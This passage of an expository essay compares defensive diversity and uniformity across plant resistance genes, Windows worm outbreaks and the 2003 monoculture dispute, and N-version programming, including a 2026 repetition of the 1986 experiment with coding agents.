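These figures make mixtures look better than they were. When mutation was frequent, specialist strains overcame both genes within the first season in almost every run that used mixtures, mosaics or alternation. Stacks usually lasted longer than one season, and 30% of them lasted for all 48. So although the mixtures mostly avoided a single strain that could infect everything, both of their genes had already failed against separate strains. Whether avoiding a universal strain is an advantage depends on how much worse it would be than two specialists. Over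 the whole simulated period, stacks controlled disease best on average.

Many fungi also reproduce sexually, which could help them overcome several resistance genes, since two parents that each escape one gene can have offspring that escape both. In *Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control*, Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues (2024) added sexual reproduction to the same simulator and ran it 60,000 times for downy mildew of grapevines. Sexual reproduction helped superpathogens in mixtures and mosaics, where the two kinds of single mutant were common enough to meet. It made little difference to stacks, which again never failed when mutation was rare. When mutation was frequent, nearly every arrangement failed, except for mosaics when the mutations reduced the pathogen's fitness. Both studies used versions of one model, so their agreement is weaker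 support than two independent results would be.

Rimbaud and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favoured stacking, because no pathogen could overcome either gene at the start. Breeders often build a stack by adding a new gene to one that farmers already grow, so some pathogens may already be able to overcome part of it. Other models suggest that such pathogens can greatly shorten the time a stack stays effective. In one model that started with every type of pathogen present, mosaics controlled disease at least as well as stacks.

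Stacking also assumes that the pathogen needs a separate mutation to overcome each gene. French breeders put two genes, Rlm3 and Rlm7, into the same varieties of oilseed rape, but a single mutation in the fungus that causes stem canker defeated both, according to *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg*. Extending the argument to layers of software security or AI safeguards likewise requires assuming that each layer takes a separate change to defeat.

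Each defence may also need to be strong enough on its own. *Are Efficient-Dose Mixtures a Solution to Reduce Fungicide Load* found in laboratory evolution experiments that combining fungicides at the lowest dose that controlled a disease could make them lose their effect sooner than a fungicide used alone, and could also favour fungi with broad resistance. If a stack of resistance genes fails, breeders lose several genes at once, which Bourguet warns could be especially damaging if they have no others ready.

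### The worry about super-races

Growers have hesitated to plant mixtures partly because they fear the mixtures will breed a super-race. The concern is greatest for orchards, where replacing the trees every few years is too expensive. Xu simulated a fungus in a mixture of two varieties, with three possible virulence mutations against each. All six mutations existed somewhere in the fungal population from the start, and sexual reproduction could combine them. Each winter killed most of the fungus, so chance strongly affected which strains survived.

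One strain eventually took over in each run. In about 66% of runs it could infect only one of the two varieties, and in only 15% did it have all six mutations. The outcome depended most on how much the mutations reduced the pathogen's fitness. When the reduction was high, at 10%, nearly every run ended with a strain that could infect just one variety. With no reduction, most runs ended with a strain that could infect both. A strain generally needed more than 25 seasons to take over, longer than the 15 to 20 years or so that a commercial apple orchard lasts. Xu concluded that the risk is too small to rule out mixtures, provided that growers change the combination of resistance genes whenever they replant.

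This is only partly reassuring, because a super-race could do serious damage well before it replaced every other strain. The time to a complete takeover may therefore overstate how long growers are safe. The conclusion also depends on virulence reducing a pathogen's fitness in other ways, and the size of that reduction varies widely between pathogens and even between mutations in the same pathogen.

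### Three years of peppers

Field trials that compare these strategies are rare because they must last long enough for the pathogen to adapt. Djian-Caporalino, Palloix and colleagues (2014), in *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing*, ran one for three years against root-knot nematodes, tiny soil worms that cause swellings called galls on plant roots. They divided a plastic tunnel into 52 plots of one square metre and grew five pepper plants in each every summer, followed by susceptible lettuce in winter. Some plots used two resistance genes, Me1 and Me3, either stacked in the same plant, carried by different plants in the same plot, or alternated from year to year. Other plots held peppers with Me1 alone or with neither gene.

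Susceptible peppers scored above 9 for galls throughout, on a scale from 0 to 10, while stacked peppers never scored above 0.2. In the mixture, plants with Me1 had no galls, but the score for plants with Me3 rose from 0.29 in the first year to 2.75 in the third. By then, the mixture no longer protected the lettuce planted after it. Lettuce scored 4.3 after susceptible peppers and 0.6 after stacked ones. The team ranked stacking first, alternation second and mixing last.

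The trial supports stacking, but Me1 was the better gene. Nematodes that could overcome Me3 bred readily, while the team never established a lasting population that could overcome Me1. Every stacked plant had Me1, whereas half of the plants in the mixture had only Me3. Plants with Me1 alone, in the more resistant of two pepper lines, still reached a score of 1.6 by the third year, so stacking did add something. The trial was also a hard test for mixing because nematodes live in the soil, and Garrett and Mundt expected mixing to work better against diseases that spread far on the wind.

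### Lasting longer or being used less

Bourguet quotes a simpler objection to claims that mixing prolongs the life of resistance genes. It comes from the plant pathologist Christopher Mundt, whose review *Durable resistance* (2014) covers the subject. If farmers plant a gene on only half of their land, fewer pathogens encounter it, so the gene may last longer simply because farmers use it less. Mundt asks, more usefully, whether a given set of genes lasts longer in a mixture than when farmers use them one after another.

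Suppose a gene lasts ten years when farmers plant it everywhere. Planting two such genes in turn gives 20 years of protection. If farmers instead plant both at once, each on half of the land, both genes must last 20 years to match that. If each lasted only 15 years in the mixture, farmers would lose five years of protection, even though a trial comparing those 15 years with the ten each gene lasts alone would seem to favour mixing.

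Bourguet found very few studies that addressed this question but, by analogy with research on pesticides, expects mixing genes to protect them for longer than using them in turn, and stacking to do better than either. The virus experiments avoid part of the objection because Chabas and colleagues kept the total share of resistant bacteria at half and counted escape from any of the clones. Lower exposure of each clone therefore cannot by itself explain why escape became rarer. But the team did not test whether eight clones used together would last longer than the same eight used one at a time.

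## Windows worms and the 2003 dispute over Microsoft's dominance

Computer worms caused epidemics that security researchers could measure. Several of the worst, between 2001 and 2003, attacked Microsoft products, and in September 2003 seven security specialists blamed the dominance of Windows. How far that dominance was to blame depends partly on how a worm's speed changes with the number of machines it can infect.

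### How a scanning worm grows

Every machine on the internet has a numerical address, and the system then in use allowed about 4.3 billion addresses. A scanning worm picks addresses at random and sends its exploit to each one. Most attempts fail because the address is unused or the machine there lacks the flaw. When an attempt succeeds, the newly infected machine starts scanning too.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this growth with an equation that epidemiologists also use. If *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, then

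d*i*/d*t* = *K* *i* (1 − *i*)

The left side is the rate at which that share grows. *K* is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour while almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. The factor 1 − *i* slows the growth later, as more scans hit machines that are already infected. Infections at first double every 0.69/*K* hours, then level off as the worm runs out of targets.

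*K* equals the number of addresses an infected machine tries per hour, multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Halving the number of vulnerable machines halves *K*, so the number of infected machines takes twice as long to double, but the worm still spreads. In Lively's model of disease, enough variety brings R0 below 1 and the epidemic dies out. The worm equation has no such threshold because it doesn't include recovery, so each infected machine keeps scanning until it finds another vulnerable one.

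If owners clean or disconnect infected machines, the threshold returns. The worm dies out when the average machine stays infected for less than 1/*K* hours, roughly the time an infected machine needs to find one new victim. Software variety lengthens that time, so its main benefit against a worm is to give people longer to react.

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, provided a rough test. On July 19, according to Staniford and colleagues, each infected server found about 1.8 others per hour. The worm's code made it stop that night and start again on August 1, when this rate, *K*, was about 0.7. Since the worm had not changed, they inferred that patching had cut the number of vulnerable servers to a little under 40% of the earlier total. The worm still spread widely again, although by the equation its doubling time had risen from 23 minutes to about an hour.

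Averages over the whole internet can understate the danger inside one organisation. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, sent only one in eight of its attempts to a random address. The rest went to addresses similar to the infected machine's own, which often belong to machines nearby on the network. Once past a company's outer defences, the worm could spread very quickly inside. Rice growers in Yunnan had met the same problem when they planted each variety in its own field.

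### Slammer, Blaster and Witty

Slammer appeared on January 25, 2003, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

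The worm fitted into a single small packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, about one packet in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5.

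The equation also shows how much software variety would have slowed Slammer. The table assumes that the worm starts from one machine and spreads unimpeded, but Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was clogging the network.

| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time until half are infected |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 37,500 | 17 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
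| 7,500 | 85 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 750 | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Many sites began to block Slammer's packets within an hour, which would have been soon enough to help only in the last row of the table. Moore and colleagues likewise concluded from their measurements that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect about 20,000 machines in under an hour. People had not thought populations smaller than that were particularly vulnerable to worms, because a random attempt was so unlikely to find a target.

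Slammer, which contained no instructions to damage anything, did its harm by flooding networks, as the same team described in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals. A flood like this also cuts off machines that the worm can't infect, so running different software did not protect against it.

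Blaster, which appeared on August 11, 2003, used a flaw in Windows itself. Microsoft had announced the flaw and released a patch on July 16. Ten days later, someone published a working exploit, which the worm's author copied. In the first hours, the number of infections doubled about every nine minutes, and researchers who monitored unused internet addresses counted roughly 106,000 infected addresses in a day. Microsoft later reported that its removal tool had helped clean 8 million machines in January 2004, and nobody has fully explained why this figure is so much higher.

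The exploit needed a slightly different setting for Windows 2000 than for Windows XP. Blaster chose between them at random, using the XP setting 80% of the time. Its author thus handled this small amount of variety by accepting that some attempts would fail.

Worms could also spread quickly through less common software. The Witty worm, which appeared on March 19, 2004, attacked firewall programs from Internet Security Systems (ISS), a much smaller company than Microsoft. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) reports that only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable and that the worm infected most of them within 45 minutes. It then overwrote random parts of their disks until they crashed. The owners had taken the precaution of installing a firewall, but ISS had announced the flaw only the day before the worm appeared.

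Only about one internet address in 360,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. But the average infected machine sent 357 packets a second, enough to find a new victim about every 17 minutes, and the rate more than doubled at the peak. A worm can therefore make up for having fewer targets by scanning faster.

Witty also started unusually fast, infecting 110 machines in the first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had prepared a list of targets or already controlled some of them. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes that explanation, so the fast start is weak evidence about how attackers prepare.

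SDSC, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, pointed out that every computer Witty infected ran Windows, so the worm still spread within a monoculture. But the flaw was in ISS's firewall code, which few computers ran. Witty is good evidence that a minority product can suffer its own epidemic. It does not undermine the claim that variety limits the damage, because the worm could destroy data on only 12,000 machines. If every Windows user had run that firewall, it could have destroyed data on hundreds of millions.

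### The report of September 2003

*CyberInsecurity* appeared on September 24, 2003, six weeks after Blaster. Its authors were Dan Geer, Charles Pfleeger, Bruce Schneier, John Quarterman, Perry Metzger, Rebecca Bace and Peter Gutmann. Most worked for security or consulting companies, and Gutmann was at the University of Auckland.

Geer and colleagues distinguished two kinds of target that could put a whole society at risk. The first kind is unique and indispensable computers, such as those that control air traffic, which are few enough for a government to identify and guard. The second kind is the mass of ordinary machines, whose owners mostly know little about security. An attack on these becomes dangerous if it spreads from one to the next, which happens easily when nearly all of them have the same flaws. At the time, Windows accounted for 94% of new operating systems for personal computers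 sold to US consumers.

They also explained why spare machines don't solve the problem. A spare helps when the first machine fails by chance, but if both run the same software, an attack that can reach both will defeat both. Protection against cascades therefore requires different kinds of machines.

The report made two further claims about Microsoft's conduct. The first was that its software was too complex to be secure. The report estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing systems. It assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code and that flaws grow with complexity, and concluded that Microsoft's systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This figure comes from a rule of thumb, not a count of actual flaws. Complexity is also a separate problem from monoculture, because a simple system that everyone used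 would still be a monoculture.

The other claim was that Microsoft locked its customers in. It tied programs such as Word and its email software so closely to Windows, and to each other, that customers could not replace one part without losing the rest. They also needed to exchange files with other people who used Office. Locked-in customers could not punish poor security by switching, so the monoculture could persist even if most of them preferred something else.

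Geer and colleagues did not want to split Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, which they thought would create two monopolies in place of one. They proposed that governments:

- make Microsoft offer Office on other systems, such as Linux, or publish the technical details that competitors needed to build compatible products;
- allow users to sue when security flaws harmed them;
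- forbid any operating system from running on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

"CyberInsecurity" claimed that a 50% cap on any one operating system's share "would moot monoculture risk". According to the worm equation, however, the cap would only have lengthened the doubling time of a worm like Slammer from 8.5 seconds to 17. The cap could keep half of the machines running if an attack destroyed its victims, which matters a great deal to a hospital system or an army. In 2005 Geer cited work by Sean Gorman of George Mason University that found that the risk rose sharply when one platform reached 43% of the machines in communication. A random-scanning worm has no such threshold, so any threshold must come from other features of the network or of the response.

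Few buyers followed the advice. The US Department of Homeland Security had signed a $90 million contract for Microsoft software in July 2003. Soon after the report came out, members of Congress questioned the department's chief information officer about monoculture. By Geer's account, the department still ended up with more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft software.

### The publisher and Geer's dismissal

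The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group in Washington, published the report. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) pointed out that CCIA's members included Sun Microsystems and Oracle, which competed with Microsoft, and that the group had supported the antitrust cases against the company in the United States and Europe. CCIA's introduction to the report accused Microsoft of deliberately adding complexity to shut out competitors. Geer said that the seven authors had written the report on their own initiative, with no funding from CCIA or anyone else, and CCIA's president said the group had no part in the content.

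Two trade groups that criticized the report had a stake in the dispute too. Americans for Technology Leadership called it "marketing by fear", and another association called it fundamentally flawed. Microsoft was a member of both, according to *Fired or Resigned?* (Mark, 2003).

Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that worked for Microsoft. On September 25, the day after the report was published, @stake announced that he was no longer with the company. It said it had not approved the report and did not share its opinions. Fisher (2003) reported in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* that company officials also said they had not known of the report until it came out, and that Geer's last day had been Tuesday the 23rd. Both @stake and Microsoft denied that Microsoft had played any part in his departure.

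These statements are hard to reconcile. If @stake learned of the report only on Wednesday, it can't have dismissed Geer over it on Tuesday. Geer had also introduced himself as an @stake employee in a call with reporters on Wednesday. Computerworld's sources said that the company had backdated the dismissal to distance itself from the report. An @stake official who declined to be named told Computerworld that the problem was a lack of "ethics and respect for clients" rather than the report's content, since Geer should have known that Microsoft was a client.

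Geer said the dismissal surprised him because speaking out ahead of the industry had been part of his job. In Fisher's *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (2003), he said nobody would ever be able to establish whether Microsoft was involved, and that a powerful company may not need to make a phone call. He also said he had asked nine academics to sign the report and all had refused because it was "too hot for their position". One of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, gave other reasons for refusing but called for an outcry over the dismissal.

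Because of the affair, the number of experts who signed or kept quiet is a poor guide to what experts thought. The affair provides little evidence about whether the argument was right.

### The replies and the 2004 debate

Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, accepted that diversity was a sound principle but disagreed with how the report applied it. He said that every computer on the internet relies on the communication rules known as TCP/IP, and that nobody abandoned them when problems emerged. A Microsoft spokesman complained that the report ignored the advantages of uniformity and that it suggested customers would become secure simply by buying a mixture of products.

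Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft made the fullest early reply, printed alongside an essay by Geer later in 2003. He argued that companies standardize to save money on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that many would have to rewrite their in-house applications for each new system. He pointed out that airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design fault grounds one. He added that computers already varied in their defences, such as firewalls and antivirus programs, and that what works also becomes standard in nature. For instance, the chemical cycle that cells use to release energy is much the same across very different organisms.

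On June 30, 2004, Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist and a former computer crime prosecutor, at a conference of the computing association USENIX in Boston. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, described the event in *Monoculture Debate*, a post on the blog of the university's technology policy centre. Charney argued that Windows machines already differed more than people assumed, and that splitting the market evenly between two systems would be expensive and achieve little. He said attackers would learn to write attacks that worked on both, and might not even need to, because Slammer had caused havoc while infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet.

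The worms partly support Charney on both points. Blaster could attack two versions of Windows, and Nimda, a worm of September 2001, had at least five different ways of spreading. But all these attacks targeted Microsoft products. An attack on both Windows and Linux would usually need a second flaw and a second exploit, which takes more work than changing a setting.

A reader of Felten's account, writing as Cypherpunk, extended the point about Slammer. Suppose that three operating systems each have a third of the market, and that a worm in any one of them could flood the whole internet. If each system has a 10% chance per year of such a worm, the yearly chance of a flood is 10% with one system and 27% with three. Felten agreed that a little diversity might make floods more likely, but thought it would help against attacks that wipe disks. If the worms in this example wiped disks instead, having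 three systems would reduce the yearly chance of every machine losing its data from 10% to 0.1%. The 2003 report's argument was therefore stronger for worms that destroy data than for those that mainly cause disruption, as Slammer and Blaster had.

Information Security News (2004) reported that about two-thirds of the audience, a few hundred system administrators and engineers, sided with Geer in wanting more diversity. The crowd was friendly to Geer, a former president of USENIX, and Felten noticed that more people raised their hands for Charney by the end. The two men's claims were also compatible. Felten voted for both Geer's claim that monoculture is dangerous and Charney's that the proposed remedy would do little good.

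In a comment below Felten's account, Geer wrote that Charney had in effect conceded the danger and changed the subject to the remedy. That seems fair, but the remedy was also part of the dispute, because the 2003 report had asked governments to impose it. Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later moved towards Charney's view, writing in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) that two systems are little better than one.

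### Whether computers resemble organisms

Most of Geer's speech was about biology. Its text, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004), compares patches to vaccines, scanning worms to contagion in crowded places, and the world's computers to the Irish potato crop. Geer assumed by default that the analogy held and said that anyone who rejected it had to prove that nature's lessons do not apply.

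Charney had objected elsewhere that a virus writer plans, whereas genes mutate at random. Geer replied that the source of new variants makes no difference as long as selection acts on them, and that an intelligent opponent just speeds up the process.

That reply keeps the comparison valid but weakens the case for diversity. In the virus experiments of Chabas and colleagues, several kinds of resistance helped because the pathogen had to wait for the right mutations. A second operating system gives less delay against an attacker who can search for a second flaw on purpose than a second resistance gene gives against a virus. The size of the difference depends on how much effort it takes to find flaws, which neither speaker estimated.

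The lessons of nature are also less clear than Geer suggested. Rice varieties planted together suffered far less blast, but surveys of wild populations found no consistent link between diversity and disease, and bacteria that all carried the same two resistance genes did better than a mixture. Even someone who fully accepts the comparison could use it to argue for a uniform population with several layers of defence. Charney did not completely reject the biological argument, saying in CNN's *Expert* (2004), "It does not mean you can't learn from it."

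Marcus Ranum, a security specialist whom Geer quoted in the speech, raised a related objection. He denied that a Windows monoculture existed, because every machine had its own mix of settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus software. Geer answered that machines can form a monoculture without being identical if the share with a common weakness exceeds some critical level, which people may recognize only after crossing it.

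The American corn epidemic of 1970 supports Geer, since hybrids with many different nuclear genes all failed because they shared the same cytoplasm. Ranum was also partly right, because small differences between systems can defeat an exploit, depending on which details it relies on. Code Red II infected Windows 2000 machines but only crashed those running the older Windows NT, although both had the flaw. Geer's definition also has a weakness, because nobody can locate its threshold in advance, so a government has no basis for choosing 50% over 30% or 70%.

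### Who pays for a product's popularity

Felten had already asked whether buyers would avoid monoculture on their own. On the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, he called the extra risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Such a product attracts more attackers, and worms spread faster among its users.

Buyers have a reason to consider this penalty because they suffer it themselves. Some may choose a rarer product to avoid it, while others will accept the risk because a popular product lets them exchange files and programs with more people. If buyers bore all the harm from their own choices, the resulting monoculture could be efficient, with benefits that outweigh its risks.

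But each buyer also raises the risk for everyone else who uses the product. Suppose every user loses one cent a year for each other user. If there are already 1,000 users, a newcomer can expect to lose $10 a year and will take that into account. The newcomer also adds one cent to each existing user's losses, another $10 in total, but has no reason to count it. If the popular product is worth $15 a year more to the newcomer than a rare one, the newcomer will choose it, even though the total loss is $20.

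Economists call a cost like this an externality, and it weakens Aucsmith's comparison with airlines. An airline that buys only one type of aircraft bears most of the cost when a fault grounds that type, so it has good reason to strike the right balance. A company that buys Windows has less reason to do so, because it bears only part of the cost of making Windows worms spread faster.

The newcomer in the example also gives 1,000 people one more person to exchange files with, and doesn't consider that either. Whether too many buyers choose a popular product therefore depends on which of these two ignored effects is larger, and Felten had no measurements of either. He added that monopolists often behave less efficiently than companies with competitors, and that different products might be able to work together without sharing flaws. After the debate, Felten guessed that real competition would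 mostly solve the problem. That is more optimistic than the earlier argument warrants, because competition alone does not make buyers take into account the risk they impose on others.

### A uniform desktop for the US Air Force

Microsoft, meanwhile, tried to make Windows itself more secure. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reported that a major update to Windows XP turned on an improved firewall by default, and that the company found few Blaster infections on machines with the update. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that its next system, Windows Vista, would scramble some of its code to make worms less effective, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Forrest and colleagues had tried this kind of automated diversity, which randomizes each copy of a program, in 1997.

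The US Air Force was requiring all new desktop computers to run nearly identical versions of Windows and a standard set of applications, and its chief information officer's staff asked for advice on the risk of this uniformity. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, gathered 18 speakers for a workshop on October 30, 2007, including Forrest and specialists from Microsoft, Google and the National Security Agency (NSA). Their conclusions are in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008).

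They divided attacks by the kind of mistake each one exploits, because uniformity has a different effect on each.

| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A machine that someone has set up badly | Helps the defender, because experts can perfect one setup and copy it everywhere |
| Technology | A mistake in the software's design or code | Helps the attacker, because one exploit works on every machine |
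| Trust | A machine's readiness to believe another | Helps the defender, because a varied group offers more ways in |

Trust attacks matter because organisations often let machines in a group trust each other more than outsiders. An attacker who takes over any one machine can use it to reach the rest. If the machines differ, the attacker can look for the one with the flaw that is easiest to exploit.

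Workshop participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common because they were the easiest. A single well-designed configuration would remove most of those opportunities, so attackers would turn to flaws in the software, where a monoculture is weakest. Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktop, but to move quickly to Vista and press the makers of other programs to randomize theirs too.

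The worm equation helps explain why they preferred randomization to a second operating system. Splitting machines evenly between two systems halves *K*. If randomization had given each infection attempt a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, *K* would have fallen a thousandfold, and Slammer's doubling time would have been more than two hours. With randomization, the Air Force would also have only one product to configure and maintain.

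Schneider's report acknowledges that this defence has limits. An attack that fails against a randomized program usually makes it crash, so an attacker may still be able to shut down machines that a commander needs in battle. Randomization makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule it out, and in 2007 Vista randomized the operating system but not most applications. Randomization also does not address misplaced trust, so the report recommended giving each machine as little access to the others as possible.

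The advice also depended on what share of attacks exploited bad configuration. Nobody at the workshop had those figures, although the report suggests that the NSA probably did. If most serious attackers were already using flaws in the software, a uniform desktop would have exposed the Air Force more from the first day, until randomization offset the added risk.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argued to a wider audience that the usual view of monocultures as exceptionally vulnerable "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture with automated diversity is a very sensible defence. Their position partly vindicates both sides of the 2004 debate, because it combines Geer's principle that attackers should not find the same target everywhere with Charney's point that two brands of operating system are a poor way to achieve that.

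Birman and Schneider went further than either on shared standards, such as the rules for web pages and email. Geer had denied that a set of rules could be a monoculture, since different teams can write separate programs that follow it, and had blamed failures across many products on their use of the same code. The workshop report counts successful standards as monocultures too. If a standard contains a mistake, every program that follows it correctly will repeat the mistake, whoever wrote the program.

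## Whether separately written programs fail separately

Running several different systems protects against joint failure only if the systems have different flaws. Birman and Schneider pointed out that systems can share a flaw when they follow a common standard that contains a mistake. Programmers can also make the same mistake independently. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from engineers who wanted to prevent accidents, not attacks.

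Engineers hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, an idea that The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978. Several teams write programs to the same specification without talking to each other. Every program then runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, any two fail together on one input in a million. There are three possible pairs, so the vote goes wrong on about three inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single program.

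In plant breeders' terms, this is closer to stacking than to mixing, because each system contains all the programs and fails only if at least two of them fail.

Airbus used separately written programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that it relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. By 2001 nobody had reported a catastrophic failure from a software design fault in a system that used separately written programs, but Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to tell how much the separate programs had contributed to that record.

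### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

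Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would produce about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely in the tests they failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine failed on all of the same tests. If the two programs had failed independently, they would be expected to share about 0.3 failures. The programmers studied on opposite sides of the country, so taking the same classes cannot explain the overlap.

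The mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. The programmers also gave similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the mistakes, since a team had already used and corrected it in an earlier experiment.

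Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, and the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines). But experience may not have helped much, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. The researchers concluded that N-version programming is less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, which is a weaker claim than saying it doesn't work.

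### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. If half of all students get an exam question wrong, two students who have never met will both get it wrong a quarter of the time.

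For each possible input, let θ be the share of all programs, by all the programmers who might have done the job, that fail on it. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ, written *p*. The chance that two programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals

*p*² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. Independence predicts *p*² alone. The two agree only if σ² is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard.

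Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. On average, one program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs (0.5% of 0.5%), or 1/100 as often.

The effect on a vote depends on how many programs fail on the hard inputs. In this table, hard inputs are always 1% of the total.

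| Share of programs that fail on a hard input | Failure rate of one program | Vote of three, if failures were independent | Vote of three, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.028% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.0075% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.011% | 0.65% |

Voting still helps in the first row, though far less than it would if the programs failed independently. It makes no difference in the second row and makes results slightly worse in the third, because the majority is usually wrong on a hard input. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does no harm on average as long as no input makes more than half of the programs fail. Using invented figures for difficulty that they considered plausible, they calculated that getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with 5 if failures were independent.

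The theory is hard to apply to a particular project because, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out, its results depend on the variance, which engineers rarely have the data to estimate.

These percentages also depend on inputs arriving at random, which is a reasonable assumption for radar echoes but not for attacks. An attacker who can recognise the hard inputs will send only those. In the second row of the table, each program would then fail on half of its inputs instead of one in 200. A low rate of joint failure in random tests is therefore weak evidence of safety against someone looking for inputs that make the programs fail together.

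### Making programmers work differently

If programs fail together because the same inputs are hard for every team, it might help to make the teams use methods that make different inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to cover this. When two programs are written using different methods, a covariance replaces the variance in the formula. It measures whether the inputs that are hard with one method also tend to be hard with the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and then the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

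Suppose that half of the programs written with method A fail on a particular 1% of inputs, and half of those written with method B fail on a different 1%. Two programs written with method A will then both fail on an average of 0.25% of inputs, but a program written with method A and one written with method B will never fail on the same input.

This result gives some support to the case for deliberate diversity, but it shows only that such methods could exist. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches a similar result for hardware. Teams that use different programming languages still have to solve the same geometry, and most of the 1986 students' errors were in geometry and arithmetic.

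### The experiment repeated with AI

N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems, partly because writing three programs costs about three times as much as writing one. AI has removed much of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little human help. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, which used 23 models between them, and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen.

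At least two of the 48 programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. This excess looks smaller than the one in 1986, but it does not show that the agents' programs were more independent than the students', because each input counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. Among the agents' programs, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, which implies that a group of 16 programs had identical failures. Programs written in different languages or by different agents still had overlapping failures.

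Most of the shared failures came from one error. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle is not always the smallest one that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

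Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller set of errors, where the specification did not define how to compare angles. The circle error looks more like the 1986 errors, in which several people misunderstood the same piece of geometry.

Voting still reduced failures by about two-thirds. A single program failed 387.44 times on average, while a trio failed 130.99 times on average across all 17,296 possible trios. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been only about 0.3 failures per trio.

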